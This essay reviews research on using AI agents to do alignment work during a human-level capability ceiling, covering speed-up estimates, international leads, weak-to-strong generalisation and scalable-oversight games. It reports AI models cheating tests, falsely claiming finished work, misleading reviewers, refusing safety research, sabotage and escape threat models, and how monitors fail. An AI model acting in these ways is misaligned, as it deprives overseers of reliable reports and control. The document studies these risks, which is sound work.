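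Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers for seven of the ten faults. The researchers all had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and were given up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average search of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

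The paper warns against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could keep trying. The winning AI score was also the highest of about 150, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the winner would on average score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value by luck alone. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the best ones. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150.

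Two earlier projects used AI agents in similar ways. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce sycophancy and political bias, among other faults. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied agents to scalable oversight. Both projects came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so they do not independently confirm the August result. Chen and colleagues have published their code and tests, so others can try to confirm it.

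### Two open questions

Most research does not come with a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question, close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training examples. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and separate credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

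The human graders rejected both agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken set-ups and run hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' own. But they tested these hypotheses on small datasets that were artificial or picked by hand, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

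Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had done the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. But anonymous conference review might not have been fairer. Kirgis and colleagues describe trials in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second round. The agents' failures were plain enough that another grader would probably have noticed them. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

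OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI gave no separate figures for alignment research. The announcement is consistent with Kirgis and colleagues' findings, since an intern in this sense does research without deciding which research is worth doing.

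### Wrong answers that look right

A research agent can mislead people unintentionally. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be the ones human judges miss, and some may be errors that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it under a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested, which a reviewer might never think to check. Current models also misreport their work when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

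Individually sound studies can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a false assumption. Suppose a new model is scheming, and ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and miss it as a result, the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, which is thousands of times higher. Copies of one AI model share their training and probably many of their assumptions, so a thousand of their studies may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges that, for the same reason, was worth only about two independent votes.

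Researchers have planted errors in papers to measure how many of them peer review catches. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 180 errors in machine-learning papers. The table compares their results with those of older trials with human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Source | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
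| People | *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* | A quarter to a third |
| Worst single AI system | Litvak | 30% |
| Best single AI system | Litvak | 71% |
| All AI systems pooled | Litvak | 93% |
| Two best AI reviewers | *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | 77% and 81% |
| Two open-weight AI reviewers | *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Under 3% |

The materials differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but good AI reviewers clearly help. Combining different systems helps more, because they miss different errors. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, and a reviewer that objects to everything would also find most errors. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. That is a serious weakness for alignment research, because the worst flaw in a safety assessment may be a test that nobody ran.

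The tests can also fail. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations missed severe misalignment in one version of a model, even though that version was very willing to join a simulated repeat of the Hugging Face attack. An automated researcher that improves scores on tests like these can fix only the faults they detect.

### Sabotage and withheld effort

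A scheming system would make errors on purpose and put them where reviewers were least likely to look. Reviewers in fields like physics or biology mostly deal with honest mistakes and some exaggeration, and seldom with authors who want the whole field to fail. A scheming system could also do mediocre work and withhold its best ideas, which even reviewers who are good at rejecting bad research would not see.

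There is little sign that models have sabotaged safety research so far. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute gave four models from 2025 simulated jobs as research assistants inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety work. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help, for example when the research would reduce a model's autonomy. Open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because people notice it, but models that turn down safety research would not be very useful for it. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it. When asked, both Claude models could tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary use.

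If a model sabotaged research, people might not notice. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a human expert play the saboteur. Human auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, and the best AI auditors did somewhat better.

Cheating for a better score is more common than sabotage and easier to catch. Chen and colleagues used AI monitors to read the records of all 1,601 methods their agents tried, and confirmed cheating in 39. In most of these cases the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so even if the monitors missed little here,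 they could miss much more from a system that was.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to have AI systems help people review research, by dividing a hard question into easier ones or by arguing opposite sides in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that this would let a crowd of untrained people judge new work in string theory, though he thinks research at the level of top human experts is much easier to review than research far above it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine the answers when those answers share hidden errors.

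Developers could also train a system on problems people can grade and rely on it to do equally good work on problems they can't. Researchers can partly test this by training a system on the easiest problems, seeing how well it handles slightly harder ones that they can still grade, and using the result to predict its performance on the hardest. The prediction fails for a schemer, which could do honest work wherever it expected people to check. To rule that out, people would need to understand what the system is trying to do, perhaps by examining its internal workings. Carlsmith thinks a large amount of automated research on this could plausibly help quite a lot, but he is not sure.

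He would use the research that people can check to improve the research they cannot easily check. For instance, researchers could keep a recent scientific result out of a system's training data, then see whether non-experts working with the system can reach the same result. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which review methods help people find them. A human-level AI workforce could run many experiments like these. Bowkis and colleagues, however, see minimal progress so far on training agents to do reliable work that people cannot easily check.

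Security and monitoring can limit what a scheming AI does with its access, but they do not ensure that its research is correct. Carlsmith would therefore use a possible schemer only for work that people can check thoroughly.

### Too weak or too untrustworthy

MIRI objects to the whole approach on the grounds that any AI system strong enough to solve the hard problems will be too dangerous to trust. On this view, the hard part of alignment is not running more experiments on current models but understanding how a mind much more capable than ours will behave, which takes deep new ideas that nobody can test safely beforehand. A system able to produce those ideas would have to plan over long periods and understand its own situation, which would also make it able to scheme. Carlsmith reports a stronger version of the view, close to Rogero's, in which any AI that does serious science as well as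 top humans will scheme by default.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports the first half of this argument, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering but lacked judgement. There is less direct evidence for the second half. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they tested older models under conditions that a careful schemer might have recognised as a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules and tried to hide it, which makes them poor candidates for unsupervised research but does not show that they had long-term aims of their own.

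Carlsmith replies that alignment research can have a distant goal without every contributing system having one. Many systems could each do a short task and know little about the wider project. He also thinks that if human-level systems arrive soon, developers will probably have built them much like the models of early 2025, which he thought quite unlikely to be scheming. This second argument is now somewhat weaker, because developers train models to work independently on much longer tasks.

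Another reply draws on OpenAI's Superalignment plan, in which human-level systems only have to align a slightly better successor. In an early test of one such step, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is an eighth of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the finished Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the stronger model to 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%.

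This is a promising result for such a small amount of data, but it supports only part of the reply. The unfinished model had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 worked to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The ten faults did not include scheming. To rely on the stronger model as the next alignment researcher, people would also have to judge whether they could trust it, and the evidence is weakest for that kind of work.

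Small risks at each step also compound. If each step has a 95% chance of producing a trustworthy successor, the chance that ten steps in a row succeed is about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that nobody catches a failure later. A ceiling could improve the odds by giving people years, rather than the weeks a race might allow, to examine the first system before it helps with the second.

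MIRI's objection is therefore weakest for research whose results can be reliably checked. There is good early evidence that AI systems can find fixes for known, measurable faults and can build and run the experiments people ask for. Proofs can also be reliably checked, but researchers still need to find definitions worth proving things about. It remains a hope that AI systems will choose the right questions, notice dangers nobody has listed, or correctly judge from a mass of results whether a stronger model is safe. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that today's kinds of experiments will be enough to produce a system that can do all of this, but he accepts that it may take conceptual advances that experiments can't supply. At least at first, people would have to make these judgements themselves, and an AI workforce could not safely move faster than people make them.

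## How much research the ceiling would buy

The amount of alignment research a ceiling would allow is roughly the length of the stop multiplied by how much faster research goes with AI's help. If the stop lasts six months and research runs four times as fast as it did before AI helped, the field completes work that would previously have taken two years. The length of the stop depends mostly on who takes part, and the speed of research depends on how much of the work still has to wait for people.

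### One company, one country or a coalition

A company that stops alone gains only the time its nearest rival needs to catch up. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model, and Google followed two weeks later. Epoch AI's data show that the three models scored within 1.4 points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap smaller than the margin of error. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI's models gain about 14 points a year. At that pace, a developer gains 1.4 points in about five weeks. Unreleased models may add a little to a company's lead. For example, Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

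A country that stops alone gains more. Scher and colleagues put the American lead over China at about six months in late 2025, and later estimates are both higher and lower. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's eight-month figure is more credible because CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some that no developer had seen, though it belongs to one of the two governments in the race. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

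In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a Chinese model from June matched an American one from the previous December, so the lag was again about six months. Epoch AI's shorter figure of four months is the lag between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. People often use this figure for China too because most of the best open models are Chinese, although some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The lag also varies by ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking.

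In October, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3% on the LiveBench test, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The scores were 81.1 and 83.4, but a gap in scores does not translate directly into months, especially near the top of a 100-point scale. By late November, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag could grow to nine months because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad.

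Most of these figures are backward-looking, giving the age of the American model that a Chinese model now matches. A stop gains the time China needs to match the newest American model, which depends on how fast Chinese developers improve from here. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 index points. By scaling01's estimates, the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai gain about 14 and 16 points a year, so they would need six or seven months to close it. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, scaling01 puts the backward-looking gap at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap, counted from the release of Mythos Preview, has central estimates of almost nine months and a range of about seven to twelve. The longer figures are less certain because they extend a trend into the future and rely on a converted score for Mythos Preview.

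Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped together but nobody enforced the stop elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. A coalition of every capable country could stop for as long as it held together. But Carlsmith worries that a sustained global pause would be hard to achieve, and he thinks it unwise to count on one.

### Why a lead shrinks while the leader waits

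Once the leader reaches the ceiling, it loses a month of its lead every month, whether or not it has begun the research. Suppose the United States had frozen development at the level of Mythos Preview. On scaling01's central estimate for Moonshot, China would have caught up just before Christmas 2026. A stop that began with the model's release in April would have allowed more than eight months of research, but one that began in mid-July would have allowed only about five.

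The follower may also speed up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how developers with less computing power try to keep pace by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Copying can be quick. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

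Epoch AI doubts that all this can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers combined. But this argument applies to a race in which the leader keeps advancing. Once the leader stops, a shortage of chips delays the follower but doesn't prevent it from reaching the same level. If the leader keeps selling its human-level model, rivals can also keep training on its outputs.

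The follower could catch up even sooner by using its own AI systems for research. Epoch AI expects companies with the most computing power to widen their lead by running more AI researchers. A leader that obeys a ceiling gives up this advantage in capabilities research because it assigns its AI researchers to alignment. If the follower's AI systems doubled its pace, it would close a seven-month gap in three and a half months.

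The leader can slow its rivals by restricting their access to chips and guarding its models. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and says that Anthropic strengthened its defences against copying in October. Withholding the model from customers would protect the lead better but cost the company revenue. To stay ahead, the leader has to resume training before its rival catches up. If its next training run takes three months, a six-month lead leaves three months for research before the run has to start.

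### How fast the research would go

AI systems can speed up only the part of a project that they do. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of the work 20 times as fast. That part now takes 4.5 days. The remaining work still takes people 10 days, so the whole project takes 14.5 days and is 6.9 times as fast.

In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work s times, the whole project speeds up by

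1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With p = 0.9 and s = 20, six months of research yields about 3.4 years of work at the earlier pace. With p = 0.5, the same AI makes the project only 1.9 times as fast, and six months yields about one year of work. Faster AI would hardly help in the second case, because even if the AI took no time, people would still need 50 of the original 100 days.

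Nobody has measured p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, for alignment research. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's technical staff reported for their own work suggests a middle case. If AI did its part 20 times as fast, a fourfold gain would put p at about 79%. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported gain is very likely too high, and it covers work on AI in general. Alignment may have a lower p because more of the work is hard for people to check.

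The table combines these three rates with stops of different lengths. The five years for a global coalition are only an illustration.

| Who stops, and for how long | 1.9 times as fast | 4 times | 6.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, 1 month | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| One country, 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3.4 years |
| One country, 9 months | 1.4 years | 3 years | 5.2 years |
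| United States and China, 2 years | 3.8 years | 8 years | 14 years |
| Global coalition, 5 years | 9.5 years | 20 years | 34 years |

The same rates matter for the choice between a ceiling and an immediate halt. If researchers without more capable AI kept the earlier pace, a halt would have to last almost seven times as long as a ceiling in the best case to produce as much work, but only about twice as long in the worst. Someone who expects p to stay near 0.5 therefore has much less reason to accept the dangers of letting AI reach human level.

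### What the formula leaves out

The table's figures are based on the AI systems starting useful work on the first day. Carlsmith points out that developers may lack the data to train them for it, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good research and few experts to give feedback. Setting systems up to do research also takes a lot of tedious practical work. If getting started took two months of a six-month stop, the best case would fall from 3.4 years to 2.3. Companies could avoid most of the loss by preparing before they reached the ceiling.

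Experiments take time no matter how many researchers are available. Suppose that 30 of the 90 days AI sped up in the 100-day project had been spent running experiments on a fixed number of chips. AI would do the other 60 days' work in three days, but the experiments would still take 30 days and the work AI didn't speed up would still take 10. The project would then take 43 days, making it only 2.3 times as fast. With enough chips to run the experiments three times as fast, it would take 23 days, making it 4.3 times as fast. A ceiling could make those chips available. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments, and a company that could no longer work on stronger models could give many of those chips to alignment. Alignment experiments also tend to need less computation. But customers who want to use human-level systems would compete for the same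 chips.

The formula already counts human review as work that AI does not speed up, provided that each result takes as long to review as before. Review may take longer, since reviewers have to allow for sabotage and for errors no person would make. If these checks raised the human share from 10 days to 20, the speed-up would fall from 6.9 to 4.1. Carlsmith suggests saving time by letting the AI research continue while people evaluate it and step in only when they find a problem. This works well if problems are rare, but if reviewers find a serious error after a month, the project may have to discard everything the AI systems built on it.

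The benefit of running more copies grows more slowly than the number of copies, because many of them will do the same thing. Suppose one agent has a 10% chance of finding a fix for a given fault. If the agents work independently, 22 of them have a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, and 50 have a 99.5% chance. Another 50 would add about half a percentage point. A project with thousands of agents therefore needs thousands of separate questions, and people still have to help choose them. Copies of one model are less independent than the agents in this example, so they repeat each other's failures more often.

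The cost of running more agents is probably not the main limit. The agents that Chen and colleagues used to reduce ten known faults cost about $4 an hour each. At that price, running 10,000 agents all year would cost about $350 million, roughly half a percent of the annual revenue rate that Reuters reported for Anthropic in July. Larger experiments would cost extra. Chen and colleagues used small teams, so their study gives little idea of what 10,000 agents would achieve.

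Companies publish little about how they divide AI labour between alignment and other work. The 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team is a rare public figure. Alignment's share greatly affects the speed-up. Suppose alignment could reach s = 20 with all the AI labour it can use, but gets only a fifth of that, and s falls in proportion to 4. With p = 0.9, the overall speed-up falls from 6.9 to 3.1. If experiments also take up 30 of the 100 days, it falls to 1.8, close to the worst case in the table. Governments could prevent some of this loss by making a minimum share for alignment a condition of using human-level systems.

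### How much research is needed

Estimates of the work required differ by even more than estimates of the time available. Carlsmith allows that a small amount of human labour may be enough to solve alignment, in which case a few months would be plenty. In 2023, OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years. If that meant four years of work at the earlier pace, a stop would need to last seven months at 6.9 times that pace, or about two years at 1.9 times. At the other extreme, Scher and colleagues say that a ban on superintelligence may have to last for decades.

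Research that would have taken 20 years at the earlier pace would take a coalition just under three years in the best case, five years with a fourfold speed-up, and more than ten years in the worst case. A single country with six months would have to work at 40 times the earlier pace. However fast its AI was, it could do that only if people did no more than 2.5% of the original work.

Some supporters of using AI for alignment imagine a still larger effort, in which AI systems that no longer need human help do thousands of subjective years of research. A system that thinks 30 times as fast as a person gets through 30 subjective years in one calendar year. The thousands of years could be either the total work of many systems or consecutive years of research. A thousand agents working at human speed for three years would put in a total of 3,000 researcher-years, which is well within reach if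 companies can run hundreds of thousands of copies. But a thousand people working for three years don't make the discoveries that a field would make in 3,000 years, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones.

To make a thousand years of progress in three years, the whole field would have to do research about 333 times as fast. People could then do at most 0.3% of the original work, and every experiment would have to speed up too. That is possible only after people have handed the research over to AI systems they fully trust, and learning to build such systems is a large part of the research's purpose. Even supporters who find the idea attractive expect that far less work will probably be enough.

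This research may not be enough, no matter how much of it is done. Carlsmith considers the possibility that work at the level of top human experts cannot solve alignment, even if it is first used to build somewhat more capable researchers. A longer stop would still give people time to discover this and to pursue other routes, such as whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Without another route, they would have to forgo superintelligence.

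Of the inputs people might control, the number of countries that stop affects the amount of research most. Going from a six-month national stop to a five-year global one multiplies it tenfold at any speed. Estimates of the American lead range from four months to nine, which changes the amount by a factor of just over two. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by 3.6, while doubling the AI's speed, s, from 20 to 40 in the best case adds only 18%. Speed matters much more once people do almost none of the work. With p = 0.99, raising s from 20 to 1,000 increases the overall gain from 17-fold to 91-fold. A project that still relies on human judgement would gain more from extra reviewers or faster ways to check results than from a faster model.

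## Whether results carry over to superhuman systems

Even 34 years' worth of research would be of little use if its results held only for AI that people can check and overpower. Under a human-level ceiling, researchers would test every method on such AI. Once the ceiling was lifted, they would have to rely on the same methods for systems where people can do neither, and they might not be able to recover from the first failure.

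In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's long list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and then correcting it. They have to train it where its mistakes are survivable and hope that its good behaviour carries over to where they aren't. He uses "first critical try" for the first time a failure would be lethal. He expects that people would solve alignment in a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. Holding AI at roughly human level could provide some of those years, but it wouldn't let developers retry with systems above that level.

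He also doubts that weaker systems will show researchers most of the problems. He expects scheming, for instance, only in advanced systems. If scheming comes about midway through the sequence in which problems appear, about half of them will appear later. Researchers could try to produce those later problems early, but they would have to predict them all, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still work when the problems arise on their own.

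### Christiano's reply

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something about it from earlier failures. For instance, he argues that researchers can study deception in weaker models and, once they solve it, study the problems it was hiding. He thinks they would lose anyway if they never solved it.

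Christiano also argues that alignment doesn't have to survive one drastic change, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. An overhang could undermine this reply. Unless governments raised the ceiling gradually, the first model built after the stop might be far stronger than the last one before it, which is the kind of leap Yudkowsky fears.

Christiano thinks that having only one critical try makes the problem much harder for institutions than for science. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it first. A ceiling on AI capabilities is meant to make them do so. But a commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* expects gradual progress to end in a jump to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it, and thinks it would be hard to stop at a system that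 can do research by itself but isn't much more competent than people.

### What researchers can imitate

Superhuman systems would differ from human-level ones in at least three ways. People could no longer judge their work, the systems could win a conflict with people, and they might have abilities or ways of reasoning that no tested system had.

Researchers can imitate people's inability to judge a superhuman AI quite well by weakening the judge instead of strengthening the AI. The judge can be a small model or a person without the relevant training, while the experimenters know the right answers. Games allow a similar test with AI that is superhuman, because the result shows who played better even if nobody understands the moves. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained only to beat one weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly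 to a strong one. A system trained to satisfy a weak judge could go wrong in the same way.

The ability to win a conflict is harder to imitate, because nobody can safely give a system a real chance to take over. Researchers can stage such a chance with a fake escape route or a simulated company, but a model that recognises the staging has no reason to take it. Two of the models that Souly and colleagues tested could recognise the staging. Yudkowsky adds that training a model to behave well in toy versions of the choice might fix its behaviour only in those versions.

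New abilities are the hardest to imitate. The nearest substitute is to develop a method on older models and then test it, unchanged, on a newer one. Repeating this for every generation would show how often methods break as models improve, though every result would still come from models less capable than the next generation. Irving describes a broadly similar failure in Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Its developers had trained it to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when they later taught it to write poetry, it would write racist poems.

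More capable models may generalise better than Sparrow did. Irving recalls Dario Amodei arguing in about 2018 that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving accepts that generalisation may improve but doesn't want to depend on it. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to think in utterly alien ways. Christiano considers this very unclear, because AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting people.

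### Weak teachers and strong students

The best-known imitation of the first difference came from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model as the teacher and a much larger one as the student. They trained the teacher on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the student on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the student on correct answers to find out how well it could do. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the student recovered:

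(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and a copy of the student trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student can outperform its teacher because it may already be able to do the task, in which case the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task to do.

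| Task | Recovered with ordinary training | What helped | Effect of using models of intermediate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 25% with the weakest teacher and strongest student | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised this to nearly 80% | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Almost nothing with the weakest teachers, over 40% across some small gaps | Models of intermediate size | Clear improvement |
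| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings, which added roughly 10 to 20 points | None |

The third task is the closest to current alignment practice, because developers train chatbots with models that predict human preferences. It also gave the worst results. When the gap between students and teachers was large, students often improved at first and then began to copy their teachers' errors. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. They developed their methods without using GPT-4, their largest model, or about half of the language tasks, so tuning alone does not explain the good results on language questions.

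They also explain why the real problem may be harder. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than these students copied a small model's. The students' original training also included human-level answers to similar questions, which may have made their knowledge easier to bring out. In a small test with image models, however, students outdid their teacher even though their original training had included no labels.

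A larger weakness is that no student had a reason to mislead anyone. A scheming student could recover the whole performance gap in every test and behave differently later. Much of the later work does not address this problem. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), theorists have mainly asked when the student outperforms the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and how the student is trained, and warns against training too long on weak labels.

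Some newer experiments include an adversary. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's violation rate close to a chosen target of 10%. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that the overseers learn exactly how much harm each step did, which they often wouldn't with a superhuman system.

### Overseers against adversaries

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as its opponent becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

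- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides and picks the right one.
- In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for sabotage in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

Each model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, on the Elo scale that chess players use. A Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equal ratings give even odds, and a Guard needs a lead of about 510 points to win 95% of the time.

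Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with general ability, as measured by a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did hardly any better. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped saboteurs more than inspectors. More of the stronger saboteurs' backdoors worked, but they were no better hidden.

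They also estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points more capable than the first Guard. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers ten times out of eleven. They assumed that each system, once successfully overseen, becomes the Guard for a stronger one, and they chose the number of steps that gave the highest chance of success. That chance was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even 51.7% is poor for Debate, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

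These numbers do not predict how a real handover would go, because the Houdinis were ordinary models told to play a part, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out. Real overseers would also have tools that the Guards lacked. The most useful result is the method for determining when it helps to proceed in small steps.

### One generation at a time

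In OpenAI's stepwise plan, each overseer supervises a system only slightly more capable than itself, but the plan's overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step.

The table applies the formula that Engels and colleagues use to an invented case. The final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to both the Guard and Houdini ratings.

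| Number of steps | Success if overseers win 99% of the time against equals | Success if they win 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 72% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 86% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 84% | 0.004% |

Small steps help a lot when the overseer has a large advantage over an equally capable opponent. Without that advantage, each step is more likely to fail than succeed, and adding steps lowers the overall chance of success. The best use of a pause at human level may therefore be to build that advantage, with secure computers, complete records and tests that a system can't recognise as tests, before anyone takes the first step.

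The earlier chain of ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, had about a 60% chance of succeeding overall, assuming that failures were independent and nobody corrected them. If reviewers catch four out of five failures, and developers repeat those steps until they succeed or a failure goes unnoticed, the chance rises to about 90%. Failures may also share a cause. If the only risk were a 5% chance that the whole method is unsound, the chain would have a 95% chance of success, but reviewers who relied on the same method would probably miss the flaw.

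The worst case for the stepwise plan is that the steps get harder. Suppose the first step has a 0.1% chance of failure and the risk doubles with each step. The first five steps would all succeed about 97% of the time, but all ten would succeed only 28% of the time, so early successes would make the plan look safer than it is. People can check the early steps best, while later ones depend more on the AI systems' own judgement.

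Irving thinks small errors could either shrink or grow from one generation of AI systems to the next. They would shrink if a system close enough to good behaviour gave its successor feedback that brought it closer still, and grow if the training method had no such tendency. Experiments offer limited help here. Burns and colleagues tried passing labels through models of intermediate size, which clearly helped only in chess. They concluded that simple versions of this method would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

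### The case for theory

Tests on frontier models approach superintelligence only "from below", as Reed's summary of the interview with Irving puts it. Debates between current models, for example, break down after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours. Today's experiments therefore can't show whether honesty would win a long debate between superhuman systems. Researchers can, however, model such systems mathematically and try to prove that honesty would win. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove such a result for any of the oversight methods in use, even in a toy setting.

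One known obstacle shows what theory could add. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the subject. Dishonest debaters could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. The honest debater could only insist that there was a flaw somewhere, which sounded weak. In principle, the same could happen with any method that relies on an AI system to explain its work, and Irving knows of no good solution.

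Barnes found this obstacle by experiment, well below superhuman level, which supports Christiano's claim that people can learn a lot before the critical try. Theoretical work then helped show how widely the obstacle applies. Resolution plans to combine theory and experiment by turning theoretical results into small experiments and later working with AI companies on larger ones.

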